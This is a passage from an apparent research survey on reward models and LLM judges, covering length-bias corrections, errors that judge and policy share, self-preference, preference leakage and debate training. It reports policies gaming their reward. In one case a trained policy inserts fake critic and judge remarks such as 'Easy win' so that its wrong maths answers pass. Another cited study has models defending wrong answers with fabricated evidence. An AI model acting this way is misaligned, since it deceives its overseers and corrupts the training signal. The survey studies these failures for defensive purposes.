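GRPO uses only the second comparison, because every output in a group comes from the same policy and prompt. At the start of training, the average of any quantity rises in proportion to its covariance with the score. That covariance is 0.1 for quality and 1 for bias, so ten elevenths of the first gain in reward comes from bias. The developer would have expected ten elevenths to come from quality, based on the figures across models.

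Gao and colleagues derive the same split between quality and noise. They point out that if the two are independent and normally distributed, true quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. The fall they observed requires something more, such as a bias that the policy can increase only by lowering quality.

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap when they re-tested a published correction for length bias. The correction fits a curve of reward against length over all answers and subtracts it. They applied it to five reward models, each of which then picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt in AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. Over all answers, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The chosen answers got worse for two of the reward models and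 better for two, by less than two percentage points in each case. A developer who looked only at the overall correlation would have missed the two small failures.

A rival correction, which removes a bias from a reward model's internal activations, did better in the re-test. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues proposed it in *One Bias After Another*, where they found biases towards length, sycophancy and overconfidence in five strong reward models. It reduced the correlation within prompts for all five reward models and improved the chosen answers for four. However, the two papers share several authors, and the other correction was not tuned to each reward model.

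### Removing a bias, moving it or overcorrecting

A developer who finds that a judge favours long answers will probably try to fix it, for instance with a length penalty or a stricter prompt. The fix can succeed, overcorrect if long answers really were better, or move the optimisation pressure onto another feature, such as a confident tone. Lamparth and colleagues call this last outcome reward bias substitution. They prove that no score computed on the audit set can reliably distinguish these three outcomes, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer in it.

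A small version of their proof uses three features of an answer, length, confidence and quality, each with a variance of 1. The judge's score is the sum of the three, and the corrected score leaves out length. The features are uncorrelated in the audit set but may be correlated in the reference policy's answers. Rewarding length in training also raises any feature that is positively correlated with length. With β = 1, removing length from the reward therefore changes the average of each of the other two features by minus that feature's correlation with length. The table gives the result for four reference policies.

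| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Bias moved, but quality improved |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Bias moved and quality fell |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrected |

The audit set, the judge, the correction and the true quality of every audited answer are the same in all four rows, so accuracy, kappa, AUC and anything else computed from them are the same too. The developer doesn't know which features occur together in the policy's writing, and can't learn this from better labels for the audited answers.

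The proof assumes that the audit set doesn't come from the reference policy. That is usually true of public benchmarks, but a developer can instead audit their own policy's answers and weight each one by exp(reward ÷ β) to estimate what the trained policy will write. The estimate is unreliable when training favours rare answers, because weighting can't recover fabricated quotations that are missing from the sample. The theorem also shows only that such cases exist, not how often they occur, so audit scores may still be useful predictors.

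### A length penalty that made a policy less accurate

Lamparth and colleagues also produced a harmful case in training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, for 600 steps of GRPO against a strong open reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens of length, with four runs for each penalty. They tested the policies on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and on factual questions without answer options (TriviaQA), where the policy also had to state its confidence.

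| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| AUC of confidence as a predictor of correctness | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they were before training, so the penalty, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

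Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that reward models tend to give lower scores to hedged answers and that hedging takes words, so a policy trained to be brief drops its hedges. This is plausible, but they did not directly test whether the pressure had moved to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, 15 of them because accuracy fell. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a successful length correction can hide harm than that the bias moved to confidence. It also covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and the 95% interval for the lowest accuracy runs from 29% to 52%.

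Published corrections rarely include the measurements that would reveal such harm. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on reducing bias in reward models and preference training, and none reported enough to establish that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own re-test. Twelve others measured an improvement in the policy's outputs but didn't check whether other biases had grown. The remaining 13 didn't establish the effect on the policy's true quality. None of the 30 measured confidence in what the policy wrote.

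### The test that Lamparth and colleagues recommend

The developer optimises the same policy once against the original reward and once against the corrected one, by best-of-n or in a short training run. The developer then compares the two sets of outputs for true quality and for features that the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues suggest tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They recommend repeating the test with a starting policy of a different lineage, because the same correction can help one policy and harm another. The measure of true quality should not use the same criteria as the reward, because it would then tend to rise with the reward.

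They define the outcomes by these measurements, so their proof that the measurements are enough to tell the outcomes apart means less than it might seem to. The test also covers only the features that someone measures, so a bias could still move to an unmeasured one.

Developers should also report the spread of the scores before and after the correction. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect as doubling β. This matters less in GRPO because it cancels any uniform change of scale.

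### How well benchmark scores predict the trained policy

A judge's audit scores might predict a good deal about how a policy trained against it will turn out, even though they guarantee nothing. Researchers can check this with reward model benchmarks, because policies have already been trained against some of the models that the benchmarks rank. Most of these benchmarks measure accuracy, which is how often a reward model gives the highest score to the best of several fixed answers.

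Some tests of reward models have predicted how the trained policies turn out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared many measures of reward models with human preferences for the resulting policies, and found that accuracy on human preference data predicted those preferences best. A reward model's scores in its weaker domains often predicted the outcome better than its average score, which makes sense if a policy can exploit a weakness in any domain. *RM-Bench* (2024) tested reward models on pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. Policies trained with the models that did well on these pairs were less biased towards style.

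Other results are mixed. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained ten reward models on labels with increasing amounts of noise. They then optimised a policy against each model. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the outcome under best-of-n and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. In another experiment, with four reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the worst policy and one that scored 73.6 produced the best. But the policies differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

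The successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025), reports results for eight strong reward models that share the policy's lineage. Their benchmark scores run from 55.5 to 68.5, but the policies trained against them all score between 59.5 and 60.7. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about −0.2, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. With so few models and such small differences between the policies, this correlation is indistinguishable from no relationship.

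These findings are compatible if benchmarks can identify bad reward models but can't rank good ones. The ten models with noisy labels included deliberately poor ones, while all eight in *RewardBench 2* were strong. Lineage also matters, since a high-scoring reward model can train a policy of a different lineage badly.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) gives a mathematical reason why accuracy isn't enough. If a reward model's scores vary little over the initial policy's outputs, true quality rises slowly during training, however accurate the ranking. For example, one judge might rank eight answers perfectly but score them all between 7.00 and 7.07, while another makes a few ranking mistakes but uses the range from 2 to 9. The second may well be better for training. The variance also depends on what the policy writes, so the best reward model for one policy may not be the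 best for another. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which would enlarge the first judge's small differences along with any noise in them.

*R-Align* (2026) reports that, for judges that write out their reasoning, agreement with the labels only weakly predicted the trained policy's performance. A score that also took account of whether the judge's rationale was sound predicted it much better, with a correlation of 0.947 when computed on the HelpSteer3 benchmark. This supports the concern about judges that agree with people for the wrong reasons. It also counts against a strong version of the view that developers must test judges on policy outputs, because they can compute this score before training. However, a high correlation among the judges in one experiment may not hold for a new judge or a longer run.

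### What testing on policy outputs costs

Defenders of measured agreement can reply that this kind of test requires a training run and still needs ground truth. A developer choosing between five judge prompts would have to train five policies and have experts rate the outputs of each. The results also go out of date, because a test after 600 steps doesn't cover what the policy will write after 1,200.

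Best-of-n sampling tests a judge without a training run. The current policy writes, say, 64 answers to each prompt, and experts rate only the answer that the judge scores highest. This is a milder test because training can move a policy much further than best-of-n does. Gao and colleagues give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1) ÷ n, which is about 3.2 for 64 answers. Best-of-n also can't find a flaw that appears in none of the 64 answers.

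Ground truth on the trained policy's outputs can be cheaper than it first seems, because the errors that training exploits become common. Experts would have to read about 1,000 answers to find one with a fabricated quotation before training, but about 15 of any 20 answers would contain one afterwards. At *GDPval*'s rate of $86 per piece of work, rating 20 answers would cost about $1,700. Measuring a small change in average quality would take many more ratings, but still far fewer than having experts supply the reward for a whole run.

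Ensuring that the ground truth is right is harder. Training that makes wrong answers more persuasive to the judge may also make them more persuasive to people. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which reinforcement learning from human feedback taught models to defend wrong answers with more convincing fabricated evidence, so human approval rose while correctness barely changed. Using another language model as the source of ground truth carries a similar risk if that model shares the judge's errors.

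## The view that judge and policy share errors

Testing a judge on the trained policy's outputs helps only if whoever labels those outputs doesn't make the same mistakes as the judge and the policy. Researchers who worry about this want to know both how many errors a judge makes and how independent those errors are of the policy's.

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A reference-free judge works out its own answer to each question and accepts any output that matches. Judge A gets 900 right, but the policy gives the same wrong answers as the judge on the other 100. Judge B gets only 800 right, but its errors are independent of the policy's, and when both are wrong they give the same wrong answer a third of the time.

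| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the judge itself gets right | 90% | 80% |
| Right answers accepted | 800 of 800 | 640 of 800 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 100 of 200 | 13 of 200 |
| Agreement with the answer key | 90% | 83% |
| Youden's J | 0.50 | 0.73 |

Judge A is more accurate and agrees more often with the answer key, but it passes on less of the reward signal, and its errors harm training more. On a question that Judge A and the policy both get wrong, the policy might write the shared wrong answer seven times and the right answer once. Judge A rejects only the right answer, which gets an advantage of about −2.6, so GRPO makes the policy less likely to write it.

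### How two models come to share errors

A judge and a policy can share errors most directly when developers build both from the same pretrained base model. In the extreme case, as with DeepSeek's V4, the policy is its own judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on a Stanford leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, did so 97% of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, sharing an architecture added 7.6 percentage points to this rate and sharing a developer added 6.6.

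Overlapping pretraining data is another likely source of shared errors. Developers take much of their data from the same public web, so a common misconception there can reach every model. This would explain why nearly all pairs of models in Kim and colleagues' data agreed on wrong answers more often than chance, including pairs from different companies. The explanation is hard to test because few companies publish their data. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, although neither company had disclosed any connection.

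Models can also pick up errors and habits by training on each other's outputs or by learning from the same human preferences. If raters like long answers, a policy tuned to their votes will write long answers, and a judge tuned to similar votes will reward them. This is a realistic worry, since surface features predict about two thirds of the human votes in MT-Bench, but it is hard to separate from the other ways models come to share errors.

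### Preference leakage

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) directly tests the route through training outputs in an experiment. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of a small pretrained model, the student, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. Preference leakage is the inflation of a student's score when the judge is related to the model that wrote the student's training data. The two may be the same model or belong to one family, or developers may have trained one starting from the other or on its outputs.

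The preference leakage score measures how far a student's win rate from its related judge lies above the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, as a percentage of that average. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives that student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. If Gemini's figure for its own student is also 20% above the average, the score for the pair is 20%.

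| Judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama and Gemini | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The score in the last row compares two judges with each other and uses no ground truth. A value near zero means that GPT-4o and Llama rate the two students alike, which they would also do if they shared a bias. It therefore does not show that either judge is unbiased.

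Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and it was largest for the smallest students. Li and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn features that recur in the data, such as formatting. These experiments concern evaluation after fine-tuning. But a developer who fine-tunes a policy on a strong model's answers and then uses that model as the judge starts reinforcement learning with a policy that already writes in a style the judge scores highly.

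### Three ways a shared error misleads a check

A judge that shares the policy's errors may mark them as correct. Kim and colleagues simulated this by taking the most accurate model from each company as the judge and marking other models' answers right if they matched the judge's own. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

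The labels used for validation may contain the same error, whether they come from another language model or from a person who also favours a confident tone. This would make the judge look more accurate than it is. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the judge accepted 80 of 400 wrong ones. Suppose the labeller also marks 40 of those 80 as right. The labels now mark 360 answers as wrong, and the judge accepts 40 of them, so its measured false-positive rate falls from 20% to 11% and its agreement with the labels rises from 89% to 93%.

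A second model brought in to confirm the judge's verdicts may carry the error too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact share of false claims that two models both accept:

both accept = f₁f₂ + ρ × √(f₁(1 − f₁) × f₂(1 − f₂))

Here f₁ and f₂ are the two false-positive rates and ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. If both rates are 20%, a correlation of 0.4 raises the share of wrong answers that both accept from 4% to 10.4%. Of 80 wrong answers that the first judge accepts, an independent second judge would catch 64 and one with this correlation would catch 38.

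More judges don't solve this. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using items that 100 people had each labelled. He estimated the number of independent votes in the panel as

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

With nine judges and an average correlation of 0.39, the effective number of independent judges is about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. A judgment counted as right if it matched the majority human label, but people often disagreed about these items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

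That reservation applies less to legal questions with a fixed answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

Language models' forecasting errors also overlap, but the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But the human range comes from other research, and if an error is the gap between forecast and outcome, a surprising outcome pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction, whether or not they reason alike.

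### Measuring how alike two models' mistakes are

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges give higher scores to models that make similar mistakes to their own. They needed a measure of similarity that doesn't rise merely because both models are accurate. Their measure, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

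CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would choose the same option on a multiple-choice question if each drew an option at random according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and every question has k options, then

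chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) ÷ (k − 1)

For example, two models answer 100 questions with five options each, always putting all their probability on one option. Each gets 80 questions right, so chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² ÷ 4 = 0.65. Both are right on 75 questions and both are wrong on 15, choosing the same wrong option on 12 of the 15. They agree on 87 questions in total, so CAPA is (0.87 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.63. If they had chosen different wrong options on all 15, they would agree on only 75 questions and CAPA would be about 0.29. Error consistency, an older measure, depends only on whether each model is right or wrong on each question, so it would be about 0.69 in both cases.

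For the main experiment, Goel and colleagues used 8,707 MMLU-Pro questions that make sense without answer options. Each of 39 models answered every question twice, once with the options and once in free text. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to calculate each model's accuracy and its CAPA with each of nine judges, all open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

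The more similar a model was to a judge, the more of its answers the judge tended to accept, with an average correlation of 0.84 across the judges. Much of this correlation would exist even without bias, because a good judge should accept more answers from accurate models, and accurate models also resemble a good judge. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all nine were statistically significant. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

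The effect was weaker for the larger judges. The four with at least 32 billion parameters had partial correlations of 0.45 or below, and the five smaller ones had 0.60 or above. The control for accuracy is imperfect because it uses the multiple-choice scores, while the judges marked the free-text answers, so some real differences in quality may remain. Goel and colleagues say they haven't established causation, which would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable.

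### Whether errors grow more alike as models improve

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and computed each model's average CAPA with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes on both MMLU-Pro and a second benchmark. Harder questions explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions, which fits the idea that tuning to similar preferences spreads errors between models.

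Kim and colleagues found the same pattern on both leaderboards. On the Stanford leaderboard, when one model in a pair was one standard deviation more accurate, the pair's agreement on wrong answers was about 5.5 points higher, even after controlling for a shared developer. Kohli's study and the study of Colombian law cover newer models, but they measure the overlap in errors at only one time, so they can't show whether it is still growing.

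Mistakes in the answer keys may account for part of the trend. Gorbett and colleagues point out that two accurate models will both appear to err on a mislabelled item. If 2% of the keys are wrong, the bad keys account for at most 5% of the apparent errors of a model that scores 60%, but up to 20% for a model that scores 90%. Two strong models would then agree on many "wrong" answers that are actually right. This would weaken the evidence for the trend but not the evidence that models share errors, since weaker models share them too.

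### How much a judge from another family helps

The obvious remedy is to use a judge from a different model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, which judged whether fixed claims were true. For this comparison, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read each model's verdict from its internal activations instead of its text.

| | Same family | Different families |
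|---|---|---|
| Error correlation, first type of probe | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims both accept, first type of probe | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Error correlation, second type of probe | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims both accept, second type of probe | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Mixing families lowered the correlation with both types of probe but hardly changed the number of false claims accepted. This follows from their formula, in which two models with false-positive rates of 20% and a correlation of 0.4 both accept the same 10.4% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.3 reduces this to 8.8%, while lowering both false-positive rates to 15% reduces it to 7.4%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far wider spread than family membership would suggest.

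This is the best evidence against treating independence as the main requirement. A developer who accepts a weaker judge because it comes from another company may miss more errors. But no policy had been trained to make these claims persuasive, so the result doesn't show whether answers that come to fool one judge during training also fool judges from other families.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove some shared errors without any labels. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share at least one error, because one of the claims must be false. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved that at least 2% to 11% were. The method misses every case in which both models accept the false claim and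 reject the true one. A well-trained judge rarely contradicts itself, so the method may miss many of the errors it shares with the policy.

### Whether a judge favours its own answers because they are better

A judge that shares the policy's errors may also show self-preference, scoring outputs from itself or its model family above equally good outputs from other models. For years researchers measured self-preference by how often a model chose its own answer. The main objection to this measure is that a strong model often writes the better answer and is right to choose it.

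Tasks with an answer key can separate the two explanations. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven others on maths, factual questions and code. They looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a maths problem, it was right 97% of the time. Models that were better at a task were also better at judging it, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

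The objection therefore holds in most cases, but not when the judge has made a mistake. When Qwen2.5-72B's own solution was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time in maths and 73% on factual questions. The stronger models were generally more likely to do this than the weaker ones, though they gave fewer wrong answers. Reasoning at length before the verdict reduced the tendency.

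In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) doubt that even these cases show favouritism. A judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognise that a solution is wrong, whichever model wrote it. So they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference. Over 37,448 comparisons, including a repeat of the experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, this removed about 90% of the measured self-preference.

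The average reduction in maths was 99%, but that average includes judges that voted for their own wrong answers less often than for other models', and these offset the judges with a real bias. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong solutions by 20 points, although this result rests on only 20 problems. On factual questions, it still favoured its own wrong answers by 19 points, and Llama 3.3 70B did so by 23. Step-by-step reasoning no longer helped consistently, and it increased the bias for some Qwen models.

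The subtraction is right for a developer who wants to rank models fairly. For a reward judge, it removes much of what matters, because a wrong answer that the judge accepts does the same harm whether or not the judge wrote it. Roytburg and colleagues got similar results when they limited the comparison to answers with the same mistake as the judge's. Their findings therefore suggest that most of what looked like self-preference is a blind spot for mistakes the judge itself makes, and a policy that makes the same mistakes will benefit from it.

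### Comparing judges with independent ratings

On open-ended tasks, researchers need another measure of quality. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers by nine models, with three raters for each answer, and had the same nine models score them. They then fitted a regression:

judge's score = judge's baseline + slope × human rating + self-bonus + family bonus

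The self-bonus applies only to the judge's own answers, and the family bonus only to answers from other models in its family. With a slope of 0.8, a baseline of zero and a self-bonus of 0.25, an answer that people rate 0.5 gets a score of 0.65 if the judge wrote it and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. The baseline and slope account for general leniency, so a judge that is lenient towards every model does not appear biased towards itself.

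GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were biased towards their own answers. Two older Claude models had almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own answers, mostly when scoring faithfulness to the source text. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. The biases were only about 0.02, and most average scores were between 0.90 and 1.00, but that was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

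The human ratings are a weak point. Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.28, though all three raters gave the same score 81% of the time. Noisy ratings can't fully account for differences in quality, so part of the extra score a strong model gives its own outputs may be deserved. Spiliopoulou and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with ratings by models from other families instead of human ratings. This eases the concern about noise but does less to rule out biases that the model families share.

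*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used only language models to measure how much a judge favors its own answers. It subtracted the win rate that three strong models gave a judge's answers from the win rate the judge gave them. The difference was 42 points for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and 2 points for one with 14 billion. This can be consistent with the finding that stronger models defend their mistakes more, because the difference is averaged over all answers and large models are wrong less often. The three reference models matched human verdicts on 74 of 100 comparisons, and the difference does not capture any bias they share with the judge.

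Style seems to explain part of the preference. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite all the answers in one lively style, the excess for one Llama model with 8 billion parameters fell from 19 points to 7. Training two models on the same data also lowered the self-preference of both. This doesn't necessarily make them safer judges of each other, since two models may stop favouring their own answers because their preferences have converged.

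### Fully crossed panels

Another way to control for answer quality is to have every judge score the same answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four open model families. For each of 194 prompts, judges from each family compared answers from every pair of families, in both orders, which gave 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment measures preference for a judge's family, not for its own answers.

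The usual statistic compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families. Awuni and colleagues show that this mostly measures how good the family is, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two. They instead compare the support a family gets from its own judge with the support it gets from the other three. All four judges see the same answers, so answer quality cancels out of the comparison. In the table, support is the share of comparisons won, with ties counting as half.

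| Family | Support from own judge | Average support from other judges | Corrected preference | Usual statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 | 0.160 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 | 0.057 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 | 0.056 |
| Yi 1.5 | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 | −0.004 |

The usual statistic makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look neutral. After the correction, both have a preference of about 7.6 points. The usual statistic overstated Qwen's preference because Qwen's answers were stronger, and it missed Yi's because Yi's answers were weaker. Also controlling for human verdicts, on the part of the data that had them, left the effect almost unchanged.

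The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The judges changed their verdict in 55% of cases when the answers swapped places, and Awuni and colleagues counted those cases as ties, which probably hides some real preference. The overall preference was positive in all 72 other analyses of the data, ranging from 4 to 23 points. The models were also fairly old and all open, so the consistent result across four families may not extend to current judges.

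Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found no such consistency in 20 newer models. They paired each model's answers with others of nearly equal quality and counted how often the model chose its own answer in both presentation orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model chose a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed no clear bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19% of the time against a baseline of 42%.

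These figures depend on quality scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. If those two models overrate Claude's answers, Claude will appear biased against its own answers when it is only scoring them more accurately. The two models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.66, and experts agreed with about 80% of the classifications of deliberately difficult pairs as equal or unequal. The direction of bias still varies too much for a developer to predict it from a judge's maker. DeepSeek-V3.2 strongly favoured its own answers, an earlier version of V3 was nearly neutral, and DeepSeek-R1 favoured other models' answers.

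Most of this work concerns evaluation, where a bonus for one family can change a ranking. In GRPO, a bonus that the judge gives to all of the policy's outputs cancels out, but a preference for particular features doesn't. Awuni and colleagues found a possible feature of this kind, which is how predictable the text is to the judge. Judges gave each token of their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to tokens from other families. Accounting for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%, although the researchers don't claim that predictability causes the preference. If it does, a policy could raise its reward by writing text that is more predictable to the judge, even when a less predictable answer is better.

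## The view that no fixed judge withstands strong optimisation

A more accurate judge, or one whose errors differ from the policy's, still has some flaws. Brown-Cohen and Kenton (2026), of Google DeepMind's Amplified Oversight team, hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find and exploit its flaws unless developers add something to the training process to prevent it.

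People who think no fixed judge withstands strong optimisation argue mainly that convincing a judge that an answer is right is often easier than getting it right. They also expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, so the policy will often become more capable than its judge.

One possible addition is to keep changing the judge. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) trains a judge alongside the policy to distinguish reference answers from the policy's own, and rewards the policy for answers the judge mistakes for references. This method requires good reference answers. The DeepMind team instead keeps the judge fixed and adds an opponent. Because the policy itself plays the opponent, the team hopes the opponent will keep pace as models improve.

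### How debate training works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to argue against each other before a judge. Someone who can't assess a whole answer may still be able to assess one disputed step, and the hope is that telling the truth is then the easier way to win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested a simple version. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback.)

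The policy first acts as proposer. It receives a maths problem, reasons in hidden text, and writes a visible solution that ends in a final answer. The same policy, with a different prompt, then acts as critic. It receives the problem and the visible solution and writes a short critique. The judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct.

The judge gives eight independent verdicts. The proposer's reward, r, is the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight verdicts favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. Both roles train the same model, while the judge never changes. After training, the developer keeps only the model's opening answers.

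Suppose a wrong but confidently worded solution wins seven of eight verdicts when the judge reads it without criticism. If the critic points to the faulty step and the solution then wins only two, its reward falls from 0.875 to 0.25. A correct solution that survives criticism now earns more than the wrong one. Because the critic trains along with the proposer, it can learn to counter new tricks as they appear.

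### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge could solve about two thirds of them. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Every problem had a known answer. The researchers used these answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that used them as the reward.

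| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge with critic | 4 | 74.7% | Accuracy stays roughly level |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% | Accuracy stays roughly level |

Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key, a gain of only two points. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but admit that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to one problem as independent. They care more that accuracy holds roughly steady after the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop.

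They also tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. (In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, it would fall from 0.77 to 0.29.) With the judge alone, the coefficient declined steadily while the reward rose. With a critic, it took much longer to decline.

The policy used crude tricks against the lone judge. One problem was to count the typing orders still possible after lunch for a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding to it. The policy answered 128 instead of 704, because it allowed only one arrival time for the last letter. It then added remarks written as if by a critic and a judge, including "Easy win", although that run had no critic. The judge repeated the reasoning and accepted it. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained such impersonation. Meanwhile,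 the judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Part of debate's stability may come from slower learning. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer, so at any step the proposer had undergone less optimisation against the judge. Training with the judge alone at the lower rate would help to separate the effect of debate from that of slower learning. But slower learning doesn't obviously explain the higher peak.

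Other changes to the procedure did not help. The policy hacked the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one than when it scored one at a time, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Making the proposer write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster afterwards.

In a side result that supports the team's pessimism, the gap between reward on training problems and on held-out problems was much smaller with a judge than with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on almost any problem, whereas a mathematical skill helps with only some. If so, a policy that learns to hack the judge on a few exploitable prompts could do so everywhere.

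### The critic also learns to sway the judge

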